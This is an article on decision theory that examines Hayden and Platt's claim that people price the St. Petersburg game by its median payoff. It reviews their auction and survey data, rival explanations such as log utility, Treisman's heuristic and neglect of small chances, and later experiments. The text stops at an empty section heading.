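# Hayden and Platt's median valuation of the St. Petersburg game

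## The St. Petersburg game, its mean and its median

In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and then collects a prize that doubles with every tail. Because a run of tails can be of any length, the average prize is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay more than a few dollars to play. Philosophers and economists call this mismatch the St. Petersburg paradox. Hayden and Platt (2009), two neuroscientists at Duke University, argued in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox* that people price the game as if they took the median of its payoffs instead of the mean. When the smallest prize is $1, the median is $1.50, which was also the typical offer in their survey. Their proposal, the median heuristic, describes what people do, and data on bids cannot establish whether anyone ought to value gambles by the median.

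According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli posed a version of the St. Petersburg game with a die in a letter of 1713. The mathematician Gabriel Cramer recast it with a coin in 1728. The name comes from the journal of the St. Petersburg academy, where Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published an analysis in 1738.

### The rules and the two averages

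The smallest prize, called the seed, is $1 here. The player wins $1 if the first toss is heads, $2 if the first head comes on the second toss, and $4 if it comes on the third. In general, the first head comes on toss k with probability 2^(-k), and the prize is then 2^(k-1) dollars.

| First head on toss | Probability | Prize | Probability × prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $1 | $0.50 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $2 | $0.50 |
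| 3 | 1/8 | $4 | $0.50 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $8 | $0.50 |
| k | 2^(-k) | 2^(k-1) dollars | $0.50 |

The mean, or expected value, is the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Every row adds 50 cents and there are infinitely many rows, so the mean is infinite. Someone who buys a gamble whenever its mean exceeds its price should therefore pay any price for this game, even though it pays $2 or less three times in four. A player who pays $20 gets the money back only if the first five tosses are all tails, a chance of 1 in 32.

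A median is any value for which the payoff has at least a 50% chance of being that much or less and at least a 50% chance of being that much or more. Half of all plays pay $1 and the other half pay $2 or more, so every value from $1 to $2 inclusive, such as $1.37, is a median. By convention, statisticians report the midpoint, $1.50. That figure depends on the coin being exactly fair. If heads came up 51% of the time, the only median would be $1, and at 49% it would be $2.

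### Older explanations of low offers

Daniel Bernoulli argued that an extra coin matters less to people the more they already have. If utility, the worth of money to its owner, grows as the logarithm of wealth, the value of the game is finite. The mathematician Karl Menger replied in 1934 with faster-growing prizes, as Neugebauer (2010) explains in a literature survey, *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*. If the prizes 1, 2, 4, 8, ... become e, e^2, e^4, e^8, ..., their logarithms are 1, 2, 4, 8, ..., so each term of the expected utility is again one half and the sum diverges as before. Menger showed that some such series of prizes exists for any utility function without an upper limit. The construction fails if utility has an upper limit, which Cramer had already suggested in 1728, writing that money beyond ten or twenty million coins gave no more pleasure.

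Other writers pointed to the limited wealth of the house, which rules out the huge prizes that make the mean infinite. Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, calculates that limiting payouts to about a billion dollars cuts the mean to $15. That is still ten times the typical offer, so a finite bank alone does not bring the mean close to the bids. Another proposal was to neglect small probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli would have counted any chance of 1/64 or less as zero, and the naturalist Buffon proposed 1/10,000. Any such cut-off makes the mean finite, but the choice looks arbitrary, as Condorcet complained at the time.

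### What changes the median

These explanations all reduce the influence of the largest prizes, by shrinking their value, treating them as unbelievable or leaving them out. The median needs no such adjustment, because for a single play it would still run from $1 to $2 if every prize from $4 upwards were raised by any amount, as Menger might do, or cut to $2.

Truncating the game doesn't change the median either. Suppose the game ends after at most N tosses, with a prize of 2^N dollars if all of them are tails. The mean of this truncated game is N/2 + 1 dollars, a formula that Neugebauer takes from Condorcet. It is $2.50 for three tosses, $6 for ten and $8.50 for fifteen. The median is $1.50 at every length, even for N = 1, when the whole game is one toss for either $1 or $2. A person who priced gambles by the median would pay no more for the full St. Petersburg game than for that single toss.

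Changing the seed, by contrast, changes the medians proportionally. With a seed of s dollars, the medians run from s to 2s, with a midpoint of 1.5s. A one-cent game is therefore worth 1.5 cents and a $4 game is worth $6, though both have an infinite mean.

A median depends only on the order of the outcomes, not on how much better one is than another. If a person's utility rises with money, at whatever rate, the outcomes keep their order and the median outcome stays the same. Bernoulli's logarithm therefore has no effect on the range from $1 to $2. It does slightly change the midpoint, since halfway between the logarithms of $1 and $2 is the logarithm of about $1.41. For one play, a median-based theory properly predicts the range, and the more precise figure of $1.50 comes from the convention of taking the midpoint in dollars.

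### Many plays

The mean of two gambles taken together is always the sum of their means, but the median of their total need not equal the sum of their medians. For example, a ticket with a 40% chance of paying $10 has a median payoff of zero. Two independent tickets have a 64% chance of at least one win, and their total payoff has a median of $10.

The same thing happens in the repeated game, where a player buys several independent plays as a bundle. With two plays, the total is $2 with probability 1/4 (both pay $1) and $3 with probability 1/4 (one pays $1, the other $2). Half the probability therefore lies at $3 or below. The next possible total is $4, so every value from $3 to $4 is a median, or $1.50 to $2 a play, with a midpoint of $1.75. For three plays, the median total is exactly $6, or $2 a play.

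This is because each additional play is another chance at a long run of tails. One play in 32 pays $32 or more. Someone who buys a single play probably won't get such a payout, but someone who buys a hundred will probably get more than one, which raises their total.

Hayden and Platt traced the growth by simulation. For each bundle size up to 1,000 plays, they generated 10,000 bundles, calculated the average payoff per play in each, and took the median of those averages. The median rises more and more slowly as bundles get larger, and they describe its growth as unbounded. A simulation can't prove this, but a theorem published by the probabilist William Feller in 1945 does. Berkes (2016), in *Paul Lévy, strong approximation and the St. Petersburg paradox*, states the theorem for a game with a $2 seed. Halving the sums gives the $1 version, in which the average payoff per play divided by ½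 log2(n) converges to 1 in probability as the number of plays n grows. This means that, for any percentage margin, the average of a large enough bundle will almost certainly lie within that margin of ½ log2(n). Once the probability of this exceeds one half, the median must lie within the margin too.

Roch's lecture notes, *Laws of large numbers*, give a proof that starts by capping every payoff at n log2(n) dollars.

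- The chance that a given play exceeds the cap is at most 1/(n log2(n)), so the chance that any of the n plays does is at most 1/log2(n), which shrinks to zero.
- Below the cap there are roughly log2(n) possible prizes, plus a correction that grows far more slowly. Each contributes 50 cents to the mean, so the capped mean is about ½ log2(n).
- The capped payoffs have a finite variance, small enough that the average of n of them stays close to its mean in proportional terms.

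Feller's law gives only the leading term, and the remainder is not negligible for bundles of ordinary size. Berkes also reports a refinement by Anders Martin-Löf, later extended by Sándor Csörgő, which implies that the difference between the median per play and ½ log2(n) stays within fixed bounds however large n becomes. The difference never settles on one value, because its distribution keeps cycling as n moves from one power of two to the next. The values for small bundles can be calculated directly. For a large bundle size, Neugebauer reports a simulation by David Tolman and James Foster of 1,000 bundles of 2,048 plays each.

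| Plays in the bundle | ½ log2(n) | Median per play | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.00 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $0.50 | $1.75 | $1.25 |
| 3 | $0.79 | $2.00 | $1.21 |
| 2,048 | $5.50 | $6.80 | $1.30 |

The median per play grows without limit, but extremely slowly. Quadrupling the number of plays adds about a dollar, so if the median per play exceeds half the base-2 logarithm of the number of plays by around $1.30, it would take well over a hundred billion plays to reach $20. Okabe, Nii and Yoshimura (2019), in *The median-based resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, also derive a scaling relation for the median payout of many plays, and they propose the median as a solution to the paradox.

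Feller treated his formula as a fair entry fee that varies with the number of plays. The formula gives a fee of zero for a single play, so it is no use in that case. *The dimension of the St. Petersburg game* (2013) notes that it also does not show which side the fee favours. The convergence is also weak. Roch shows that, with probability one, the running average in an endless sequence of plays will exceed any given multiple of ½ log2(n) infinitely often, each time the player hits a sufficiently long run of tails.

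### Infinite or undefined

Hayden and Platt also claim that the expected value of the game "is not infinite, but is instead undefined". They conclude that no bid conflicts with theory and that there is no paradox. Their reasons are that the mean is a poor measure of central tendency for a distribution so far from Gaussian, that repeated samples do not converge on any value, and that the game's infinite variance violates an assumption of the law of large numbers.

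The claim is mistaken, because when no payoff is negative, every term in the sum for the mean is zero or more, and the running total can never fall. The total either approaches a finite number or grows past every finite number, and reordering the terms doesn't change which of these happens. The mean of a non-negative payoff therefore always exists, though it may be infinite. Some writers, including Neugebauer on this game, use "does not exist" to mean "is not finite", which is harmless. But Hayden and Platt distinguish "undefined" from "infinite", and their conclusion that the paradox disappears depends on that distinction.

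The appeal to the law of large numbers fails as well. The strong law, as Roch proves it, requires a finite mean but places no condition on the variance. A coin game in which the prize grows by half with each tail, instead of doubling, can have a mean of $2 and infinite variance, and its average over many plays still converges to $2. The average in the St. Petersburg game cannot converge to a finite number because the mean is infinite. Under Roch's theorem for that case, the running average goes to infinity with probability one. If every payoff is capped at some large sum M, the average of the capped payoffs converges to the capped mean, and the true average can never be lower than the capped average. Since the capped mean rises without limit as M rises, the true average must eventually pass any level. Repeated play therefore supports the infinite mean, as does the rising curve in Hayden and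 Platt's own simulation.

A distribution doesn't have to be a bell curve to have a mean. The payoff of a single coin toss for $1 or $2 is far from Gaussian, but its mean is $1.50. Extreme skew is a good reason to distrust the mean as a summary of what a single play will bring, and the argument for the median may require no more than that. The paradox remains, however, because a person who offers $1.50 for the game is not ranking gambles by their mean payoff in dollars.

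By contrast, the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek devised in 2004, has a truly undefined expectation. The player again tosses until the first head, on toss n, then wins 2^n/n units of utility if n is odd or loses that amount if n is even. Multiplied by their probabilities, the payoffs form the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, which sums to about 0.69 in that order. Repeatedly taking one positive term and then two negative ones halves the sum. Other orders can give any total, including plus or minus infinity, because the gains and the losses each add up to infinity.

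Nothing in the rules favours one order. Nover and Hájek imagine the payoffs written on a stack of cards, one for each possible outcome. If someone drops the cards and picks them up in a different sequence, the game is still the same. In *Perplexing expectations* (2006) they argue that the Pasadena game is a more serious problem for decision theory than the St. Petersburg game. An infinite mean at least ranks a gamble above every finite sum, whereas an undefined mean gives no ranking. Kenny Easwaran proposed a "weak" expectation for such cases, based on convergence in probability, the kind of convergence in Feller's law. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, accepts that the Pasadena game has a weak expectation but uses a modified version of the game to argue that weak expectations can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth.

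The median of the Pasadena game is 2 units, because losses have a total probability of one third, the win of 2 units on the first toss has a probability of one half, and every other win is larger.

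## What Hayden and Platt did and found

If people price the St. Petersburg game by its median, they should offer between $1 and $2 for a single play. They should offer proportionally more when the seed rises, no more when the game can run longer, and more per play when they buy several plays at once. Hayden and Platt tested the first prediction with real money and all four with hypothetical questions.

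### The auction

Twenty undergraduate and graduate students at Duke took part in the real-money study. A week beforehand, Hayden and Platt gave each student either $5 or $10, chosen at random, so that the students would think of the money as their own by the time they bid.

The students bid in a version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction, in which a person bids against a random price instead of against other people. The script appears in Hayden and Platt's *Supplement to "The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg Parados"*. It has three steps:

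1. The experimenter explains the auction and the game, answers questions, and offers pen and paper for calculations.
2. The student names a bid. A folded slip of paper already carries the random price, which the student can't see.
3. They open the slip. If the bid is above the price, the student pays the price (not the bid) and plays the game. If the bid is below the price, there is no sale.

This design is meant to make it best for students to bid exactly what they think the game is worth. Suppose a student thinks it is worth $3. Bidding $5 would only add purchases at prices between $3 and $5, which is more than the game is worth to the student, and bidding $1 would miss good deals at prices between $1 and $3. Lusk, Alexander and Rousu (2004), in *Designing Experimental Auctions for Marketing Research*, show that the strength of this incentive depends on how the random prices are distributed.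 When few prices are near a person's true value, an inaccurate bid costs very little.

Hayden and Platt drew the price from the game's prizes and then added or subtracted a cent. The price was therefore $0.99 or $1.01 half the time, $1.99 or $2.01 a quarter of the time, and at least $3.99 otherwise. This is a problem because every bid from $1.02 to $1.98 led to the same purchases, so a student had no reason to prefer a bid of $1.75 to one of $1.50.

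The median bid was $1.75. A student who valued the game at $2 would have lost about an eighth of a cent, on average, by bidding $1.75, because the only worthwhile price they would have missed was $1.99, which had a one-in-eight chance of coming up and would have saved them one cent. A student who valued the game at $10 would have lost almost $2.90 on average with the same bid. The auction is therefore reasonable evidence that most of these students did not value the game at many dollars, but it can't show where between $1 and $2 their valuations lay. Hayden and Platt report only the median of the 20 bids, which is the average of the middle two, so $1.75 could have come from bids of $1.50 and $2.

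Bids in such auctions also tend to move towards the most likely price. Tymula, Woelbert and Glimcher (2013), in *Flexible valuations for consumer goods as measured by the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism*, had 27 volunteers bid repeatedly for a backpack, an iPod and a pair of headphones. In each round they told the volunteers which price had a 51% chance of being drawn. When that price was within $3.35 of a person's average bid for the item, each dollar increase in the price raised the bid by about 41 cents. Palma, Drichoutis and Horlick (2025), in *Payoff variance in preference elicitation with the BDM mechanism*, call the evidence that the range of prices affects bids "overwhelming". In Hayden and Platt's auction the most likely price was about $1, and the script told students that the price came from the possible outcomes of the game, so a similar effect would have lowered their bids.

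Tymula and colleagues note another difficulty. The economists Karni and Safra showed that when the item for sale is itself a gamble, the auction may not reveal a person's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the person values exactly as much as the gamble. Suppose, for example, that a student judged the whole auction by the median net gain. A bid of $1.50 leads to no sale half the time and to a gain of more than a cent only a quarter of the time, so the median gain is zero. Every other bid also has a median gain of zero, so the student would have no reason to choose one over another. The auction can reveal a median valuation only if students first price the game by itself and then treat each possible price as a separate decision.

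### Bids for a single play

For the hypothetical study, Hayden and Platt emailed invitations to 700 readers of a *New York Times* article about the behavioural economist Dan Ariely who had left their addresses. They closed the survey after two weeks, when 200 people had responded. The first 100 took one survey and the rest took another, so early and late respondents priced different variants of the game. Both surveys began by asking the most the respondent would pay to play the standard game. Twenty students from an introductory psychology class answered only that question, bringing the total to 220 respondents.

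| Bid | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 14 | 6.4% |
| More than $0, less than $1 | 26 | 11.8% |
| $1 | 68 | 30.9% |
| Between $1 and $2 | 13 | 5.9% |
| $2 | 43 | 19.5% |
| More than $2 | 56 | 25.5% |

The median bid was $1.50 and the highest was $50,000. That one bid adds $227 to the average of all 220 bids, so the median is the sensible summary. But the median bid summarizes the whole group, so it can match the game's median payoff without anyone having considered that payoff. If half the group bid the smallest prize, $1, and the other half bid the second smallest, $2, the median bid would also be $1.50.

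The bids peak at $1 and $2, and the median falls between the peaks, where there are few bids. Only 13 people bid between $1 and $2, seven of them $1.50. In ascending order, the last bid of $1 is number 108 and the first bid of $2 is number 122, and the median is the average of numbers 110 and 111. If three people who bid more than $1 had bid $1 instead, the median would have dropped to $1. To raise it to $2, twelve people who bid less than $2 would have had to bid $2 instead.

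The heuristic strictly predicts a range, not a single value, so a median bid of $1 would also have fitted it. The exact match at $1.50 therefore adds little support. A better test is how many individuals bid within the range, and 124 of the 220 (56%) bid from $1 to $2 inclusive. Many of them may have had other reasons, however. For example, $1 is the most a person can bid without risking a loss.

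The 40 people who bid less than $1 are hard to explain on any theory, since the game always pays at least $1. They may have disliked gambling, distrusted the offer or misread the question. Only 55% of respondents fit Hayden and Platt's conclusion that bids are lower than twice the smallest payoff, because 99 people offered $2 or more. The survey establishes more firmly that bids were low overall. Three quarters of the respondents offered $2 or less, far below the average payoff of about $15 if the game's prizes stopped at about a billion dollars.

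Hayden and Platt found no significant difference between the real and hypothetical bids and concluded that the method of asking did not strongly influence choices. With only 20 real bids, a test could detect only large differences. Hypothetical questions usually raise bids. Lusk and colleagues cite a review of 29 studies in which people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average. These medians show no sign of such an effect.

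### Changing the game

About 100 web respondents priced each variant, not the 220 that Hayden and Platt mention in their discussion. The 20 students from the auction also answered written questions about the variants, and their answers did not differ significantly from the web respondents'.

The table compares the midpoint of the median range with the competing predictions. The predictions for the seeds and the repeated game are those that Hayden and Platt attribute to their rivals.

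| Variant | Median | Rival prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds of $0.01, $0.50, $1 and $4 | $0.015, $0.75, $1.50 and $6 | Diminishing utility or a limited bank: higher bids relative to the seed when the seed is small | Close to 1.5 times the seed throughout |
| At most 3, 5, 8, 10 or 15 tosses | $1.50 at every length | The mean: $2.50, $3.50, $5, $6 and $8.50 | $1.50 or $2, with no significant differences |
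| 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 plays | About $1.50, $2.90, $4.60 and $6.30 per play | Diminishing utility or a limited bank: lower bids per play as plays increase | Higher bids per play each time, and above the median for 100 and 1,000 plays |

Bids were not a smaller multiple of the first prize when the first prize was larger. A limit on the bank's funds would predict that pattern, because the bank can pay for more doublings when the first prize is small. If prizes above a billion dollars don't count, the mean is 18.5 times the first prize in the one-cent game but only 14 times the first prize in the $4 game. Diminishing utility would have a similar effect if large prizes matter less to a person simply because they are large sums.

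Any rule that scales with the prizes would also predict these results. For example, if a person's utility is a fixed power of the prize, multiplying every prize by four multiplies the certainty equivalent by four. The order of the questions could also have produced them, because everyone who priced the other seeds had already priced the $1 game and could have scaled that first bid up or down, however they had arrived at it. The results count against explanations that depend on a fixed sum of money, such as the size of the bank, but they don't favor the median over these other explanations.

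The truncated games remove any doubt about whether the bank can pay, since it can surely cover a top prize of $32. If that doubt alone were holding bids down, people should have offered up to $3.50 for the five-toss game and $8.50 for the fifteen-toss game. Bids stayed at $1.50 or $2, which is strong evidence that people were not pricing these games by their mean payoff.

The evidence that length made no difference at all is weaker. Hayden and Platt compared the bids with a rank-sum test, which assumes that the two sets of answers come from different people. But the same respondents priced the games of 5, 8, 10 and 15 tosses, and a test that compared each person's own bids would have been more likely to detect a small change. Because so few people bid between $1 and $2, a small shift in the answers could also move the median bid from $1.50 to $2.

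The three-toss game has a separate flaw. According to the supplement, respondents read that they would receive $8 if the fourth flip came up heads, but the question left out what would happen if it came up tails. Taken literally, the game has a one-in-sixteen chance of paying nothing, which makes the mean $2 instead of $2.50 and the median exactly $1.

**Repetition.** Bids per play rose with the number of plays, as the median per play does, and every difference was statistically significant. This rules out the simplest form of the heuristic, in which a person multiplies the median for one play by the number of plays, because bids would then stay at $1.50 a play. People would instead need some sense of the median for the whole bundle, which Hayden and Platt themselves found by simulating thousands of bundles. They suggest that respondents grasped the pattern intuitively, and that the high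 bids for 100 and 1,000 plays reflect the difficulty of the calculation or other factors.

These bids were also hypothetical. At the median, a bundle of 1,000 plays would cost about $6,300, and a survey respondent can promise that sum without having to pay it. If people overstate large hypothetical payments more than small ones, that could produce some of the rise.

The rival prediction is also less clear than Hayden and Platt suggest. They argue that diminishing utility must lower the value of each play as plays accumulate, but buying several plays also spreads the risk, which can matter more. If utility is the logarithm of the total prize, the certainty equivalent rises from $2 for one play to about $2.41 per play for two. Higher bids per play for larger bundles are therefore consistent with at least some versions of the theory the experiment was supposed to rule out.

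### What respondents wrote

Respondents could explain each bid in a comment box. Hayden and Platt sorted the 254 comments they received into six categories:

| Category | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Median or chance of a given outcome | 105 | 41.3% |
| Other or irrelevant | 91 | 35.8% |
| Aversion to risk or gambling | 29 | 11.4% |
| Simulation, such as flipping a coin a few times | 13 | 5.1% |
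| Utility curve | 8 | 3.1% |
| Limited resources or distrust | 8 | 3.1% |

Hayden and Platt take the first category as support for the median, but its name also covers people who think about the chance of winning some amount without looking for the amount that has a 50% chance. Only looking for that amount counts as using the median. The example that Hayden and Platt chose for the category came from someone who bid $8, over five times the median payoff, and correctly noted that there was one chance in eight of getting the $8 back or more and one in sixteen of winning at least twice as much.

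The survey's introduction had also told respondents that the first head has a 50% chance of coming on the first toss, 25% on the second and 12.5% on the third, so it isn't surprising that many of them mentioned such figures. The comments suggest that people paid attention to the chances of particular prizes and seldom reasoned from a utility curve or the bank's limited funds, but they don't show how many people used the median.

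### The limits of the claim, and the unreported questions

Hayden and Platt claim that estimating the median, "or some other ordering statistic", is a critical step in this particular task, but they don't believe that people decide about risks only by finding the median outcome. They suspect that people choose among several strategies or combine them, and they accept that many other models might explain the results. Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues later offered one in *A Resource-Rational Process-Level Account of the St. Petersburg Paradox* (2019). In their model, a person imagines a single outcome and bids accordingly, and large prizes are more likely to come to mind than their true odds warrant.

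Hayden and Platt also decline to extend the heuristic beyond the St. Petersburg game, leaving that to later studies. Yet their own surveys included questions that bear on it, for which they report no results. Three of them offered gambles with the same mean and different medians:

| Chance of each payoff | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of $0, 60% of $10, 20% of $100 | $26 | $10 |
| 20% of $0, 60% of $20, 20% of $70 | $26 | $20 |
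| 20% of $0, 60% of $26, 20% of $52 | $26 | $26 |

If people valued ordinary gambles by the median, their bids should have risen from the first of these to the last. Other questions offered a 0.1% chance of $10,000, a 1% chance of $1,000 and a 10% chance of $100. Each has a mean of $10 and a median of zero, so anyone who valued them by the median would have bid nothing.

Two of the unreported coin games could have helped explain the bids for the standard game. In one, the prizes quadrupled with each tail, from $1 to $4 to $16, so the midpoint of the median range was $2.50, well below the second prize of $4. In the standard game, the two are only 50 cents apart. The other game had a seed of 99 cents and might have shown whether the peaks at $1 and $2 came from the prizes or from a liking for round numbers.

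## Whether the median explains what people do

Several other rules also predict bids close to $1.50 for the St. Petersburg game, so the bids Hayden and Platt collected can't show which rule people follow. Games in which the median and the other rules predict different choices provide better evidence. In most of those games, many or most people don't choose as the median predicts.

### Other rules that fit the same bids

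In 1983 the psychologist Michel Treisman proposed the expectation heuristic, in which people estimate how many tosses the game will last and bid the prize for that length. The average number of tosses is two, and the prize for a first head on the second toss is $2. Because $2 is also the upper end of the median range, bids for a single play hardly help in choosing between the two explanations. Hayden and Platt prefer the median because typical bids were below $2. They also say that Treisman's heuristic implies the same bid per play however many plays people buy, whereas actual bids per play rose with the number of plays.

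Bottom, Bontempo and Holtgrave (1989), in *Experts, Novices, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, had already tested Treisman's heuristic on students and on specialists in statistics, economics and management science. According to Neugebauer, participants wrote down hypothetical bids for a game with a $2 seed, for the same game with $5 or $10 added to every prize, and for a game with a $4 seed. The heuristic predicts bids of $4, $9, $14 and $8, which are again the upper ends of the median ranges. Both groups' bids fitted it. But when Bottom and colleagues asked which versions people preferred, only the students' answers fitted the heuristic, and the largest group of experts seemed to follow some other strategy. So a rule that describes how people price a game may not describe how they choose between games.

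Logarithmic utility also fits, if people apply it to the prize alone and ignore their wealth and the price they pay. Hayden and Platt don't work out this version. The base-2 logarithms of the prizes are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and their probability-weighted average is 1, so the certainty equivalent is $2 and is proportional to the seed. If the game ends after at most N tosses, the average logarithm is 1 − 2^(-N), so the certainty equivalent is $1.83 for three tosses, $1.96 for five and almost exactly $2 for fifteen.

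Bundling two plays raises this value to $2.41 per play, as shown earlier, because the average of two prizes is never less than their geometric mean (the square root of their product) and is greater whenever the prizes differ. The logarithm of the geometric mean is the average of the two prizes' logarithms, so its expected value is 1, as for a single play. The expected logarithm of the average prize must therefore exceed 1, so each play in the bundle is worth more than $2. The same inequality holds for any number of plays, so this utility function always predicts higher bids per play for a bundle than for a single play.

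A more sharply curved utility function also reproduces the $1.50 value. If utility is minus one divided by the prize, the game's expected utility is −2/3, which is the utility of exactly $1.50. The table compares the rules, including their predictions for a game with quadrupling prizes that Hayden and Platt put in a survey but did not report.

| Rule | One play | At most three tosses | $4 seed | Two plays, per play | Prizes of $1, $4, $16, ... |
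|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (midpoint) | $1.50 | $1.50 | $6 | $1.75 | $2.50 |
| Treisman's heuristic | $2 | About $2 | $8 | $2 | $4 |
| Logarithm of the prize | $2 | $1.83 | $8 | $2.41 | $4 |
| Minus one divided by the prize | $1.50 | $1.49 | $6 | $1.80 | $1.75 |

Neither utility function realistically describes choice in general. The reciprocal one values a coin toss for $1 or $1,000 at just under $2. The logarithmic one works only because it leaves out wealth. A person with $1,000 who applied the logarithm to total wealth, as Daniel Bernoulli did, would pay almost $6 for the game. Still, Hayden and Platt's data can't distinguish the median from a strong dislike of risk applied to the prize alone.

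### A single imagined prize

In the model of Nobandegani and colleagues, people normally imagine a few outcomes, but in this application they imagine only one. A prize of x dollars has utility u = x^0.35, and the chance that it comes to mind is proportional to its true probability times the square root of u(1 + u). People therefore imagine the $1 prize about 39% of the time instead of 50%, and a prize of $8 or more about 23% of the time instead of 12.5%. The model normally corrects for this bias by giving overrepresented outcomes less weight, but with only one outcome the weights cancel, so the person's estimate is the utility of the imagined prize.

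Nobandegani and colleagues say their model reproduces four findings: bids change little when the game is truncated, rise with repetition, are usually below twice the seed, and depend linearly on the seed. They accept that the median explains all four, but object that it is too specific to this game and neglects evidence that people overestimate the chance of extreme events. Their model also accounts for several effects in other risky choices.

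The median fits the St. Petersburg data poorly. For a $10 seed, the plotted average bids reach at most about $4.50, although the game pays at least $10 and the midpoint of the median range is $15. The reported correlation between seeds and bids is high, but a correlation only measures how closely the points follow a straight line. In Hayden and Platt's survey, the bids were also about 1.5 times the seed throughout.

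The plotted bids may be utilities that were never converted back into dollars, because the model's average utility is about 1.8 for a $1 seed and about 4 for a $10 seed. In dollars, the median imagined prize would be $2 for a $1 seed and $20 for a $10 seed, which is closer to the survey. Repeated play is also a problem, because the plotted bids for ten plays are no higher than about $18. If those bids cover all ten plays, they come to at most about $1.80 a play, which leaves little room for the rise per play that Hayden and Platt found.

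### Short games for real money

Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008), in *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries*, offered truncated games to 30 people at the University of Magdeburg. The prize started at €2 and doubled with each toss, but a game paid nothing if every toss came up tails, so a game of at most N tosses had a mean payout of N euros. Each person decided whether to buy each of nine games at a price 25 cents below its mean payout. One decision was then drawn at random and carried out, and people paid with their own money.

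| Most tosses | Price | Median prize | Share who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0.75 | €0 to €2 | 87% |
| 2 | €1.75 | €2 | 87% |
| 3 | €2.75 | €2 | 80% |
| 4 | €3.75 | €2 | 63% |
| 5 | €4.75 | €2 | 53% |
| 6 | €5.75 | €2 | 43% |
| 7 | €6.75 | €2 | 27% |
| 8 | €7.75 | €2 | 20% |
| 9 | €8.75 | €2 | 17% |

Cox and colleagues used these choices to test whether people value the games by their mean. Anyone who did would have bought all nine, but 26 of the 30 people refused at least one.

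They did not consider the median, but the same choices test it. A person who used the median, taking the midpoint of €1 as the median of the one-toss game, would buy the first two games and refuse the rest. This pattern matches 171 of the 270 choices (63%), while buying every game matches 143 (53%) and buying only the games of up to five tosses matches 199 (74%). The three-toss game gives the clearest evidence, because its price was above the median and 24 of the 30 people bought it. Unless some of them made a mistake, at most six people could have been following the median.

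The price rose with the length of the game, so the results don't show that people valued longer games more. If everyone had a fixed maximum price for all but the shortest games, acceptance would also have fallen as prices rose. But half the group would have needed a maximum of roughly €5, about 2.5 times the seed, whereas the typical bid in Hayden and Platt's survey was 1.5 times the seed.

### Losses and waiting times

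A second set of experiments, reported by Cox, Kroll and colleagues in *The St. Petersburg Paradox Despite Risk-seeking Preferences*, reversed the game. Fifteen students could accept n euros to play a game of at most n tosses in which they had to pay the prizes. If the first head came on toss i, they paid 2^i euros, and if no head came, they paid nothing. The expected gain from accepting was zero for every n.

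Cox and colleagues don't discuss the median result. From two tosses upwards the median payment is €2, so the median result for n tosses is a gain of n − 2 euros, or €1 for three tosses and €7 for nine. A person who used the median should therefore become more willing to play as the game gets longer. In fact refusals rose from 40% for one toss to 47% for two and 67% for three, and continued to rise with length (a rank correlation of 0.98). None of the 15 students became more willing to play as n increased.

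The obvious reason for refusing is the small chance of a very large loss. In the nine-toss game a player comes out ahead slightly more than seven times in eight but has one chance in 512 of losing €503. The size of that loss has no effect on the median. Some students may have doubted that they would really have to pay so much, but that doubt would have made the long games more attractive.

The pattern was the same when the stakes were time. Fifty other students faced a wait of either 10 or 45 minutes in a laboratory cabin, without books or devices. They could cut the wait by n minutes if they agreed to play a game that would add 2^i minutes. The median result was a saving of n − 2 minutes, but refusals again rose with n. Only four of the 50 became more willing to play as n increased. Among those with the 10-minute wait, two refused every game and nobody accepted all nine.

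Another 36 students chose between a fairly safe wait of 30 or 40 minutes and a risky wait of 5 or 60 minutes, as the chance of the shorter wait rose from 10% to 100% in ten-point steps. Cox and colleagues classed 27 of them as risk-seeking because they switched to the risky wait when the chance was 40% or less. At 40%, where 19 of the 27 switched, the risky wait was only two minutes longer on average, so most of these students were only mildly risk-seeking. But the median risky wait was 60 minutes, compared with 40 for the safe one. Someone who compared medians would have switched at 50% or 60%, and only six of the 36 students did so.

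Hayden and Platt could reply that they never applied the median to losses or delays. The heuristic could then still hold for the standard game, but this reply does not explain why people would use the median for that game and stop using it when the same payoffs become losses.

### Ignoring small chances

Neugebauer tested a different explanation, that people treat sufficiently unlikely prizes as impossible. If they do, raising the maximum prize should increase bids only until the added prizes are that unlikely. He tested each maximum on a different group of people, with a €1 seed.

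- In classroom auctions in Hannover, economics students bid their own money for games with a maximum of €250, €1,000 or €10,000, or with no stated maximum. The median bids lay between €1.50 and about €2, with no significant differences.
- In a university restaurant in Hannover, 361 people stated the most they would pay. The median was €1 for a maximum prize of €10, €2 for a maximum of €16, and €3 for maximums of €32, €50, €100 and €1,000.
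- In classroom auctions in Granada, with more than 230 students, the median bid was €1.10 for a maximum of €16. It ranged from €1.50 to €2 for maximums of €32, €64, €128 and €1,024.

Neugebauer concludes that people neglect probabilities below about 1/32. His descriptions of the exact cut-off vary between 1/16 and 1/64.

The rise in bids at the lower maximums counts against the median, which lies between €1 and €2 in all of these games. Logarithmic utility over prizes also fits poorly, since it predicts a change of only about ten cents between a maximum of €10 and one of €32. The rise is too steep for the mean too, which grows only from about €2.60 to €3.50, while the median bid in the restaurant tripled. The interviewers repeated the highest possible prize before asking people to confirm their answer, which may have influenced their bids.

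The evidence that bids stop rising is weaker. Each comparison had less than a 50% chance of detecting a small difference. Neugebauer estimates a 98.6% chance that at least one test would have found a small effect, but he multiplies error rates as if the tests were independent. Many of the tests share a group of participants, so the true chance is probably lower. The average offer in the restaurant rose from €3.56 when the maximum was €32 to €5.91 when it was €1,000, although a few very high answers strongly affect such averages.

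The reversed games are also a problem for this explanation. Someone who ignored the small chance of a large loss would accept the long games, as would someone who used the median. People may ignore improbable gains and still worry about improbable losses, but then neglect of small chances is not a general rule either.

### Ordinary lotteries

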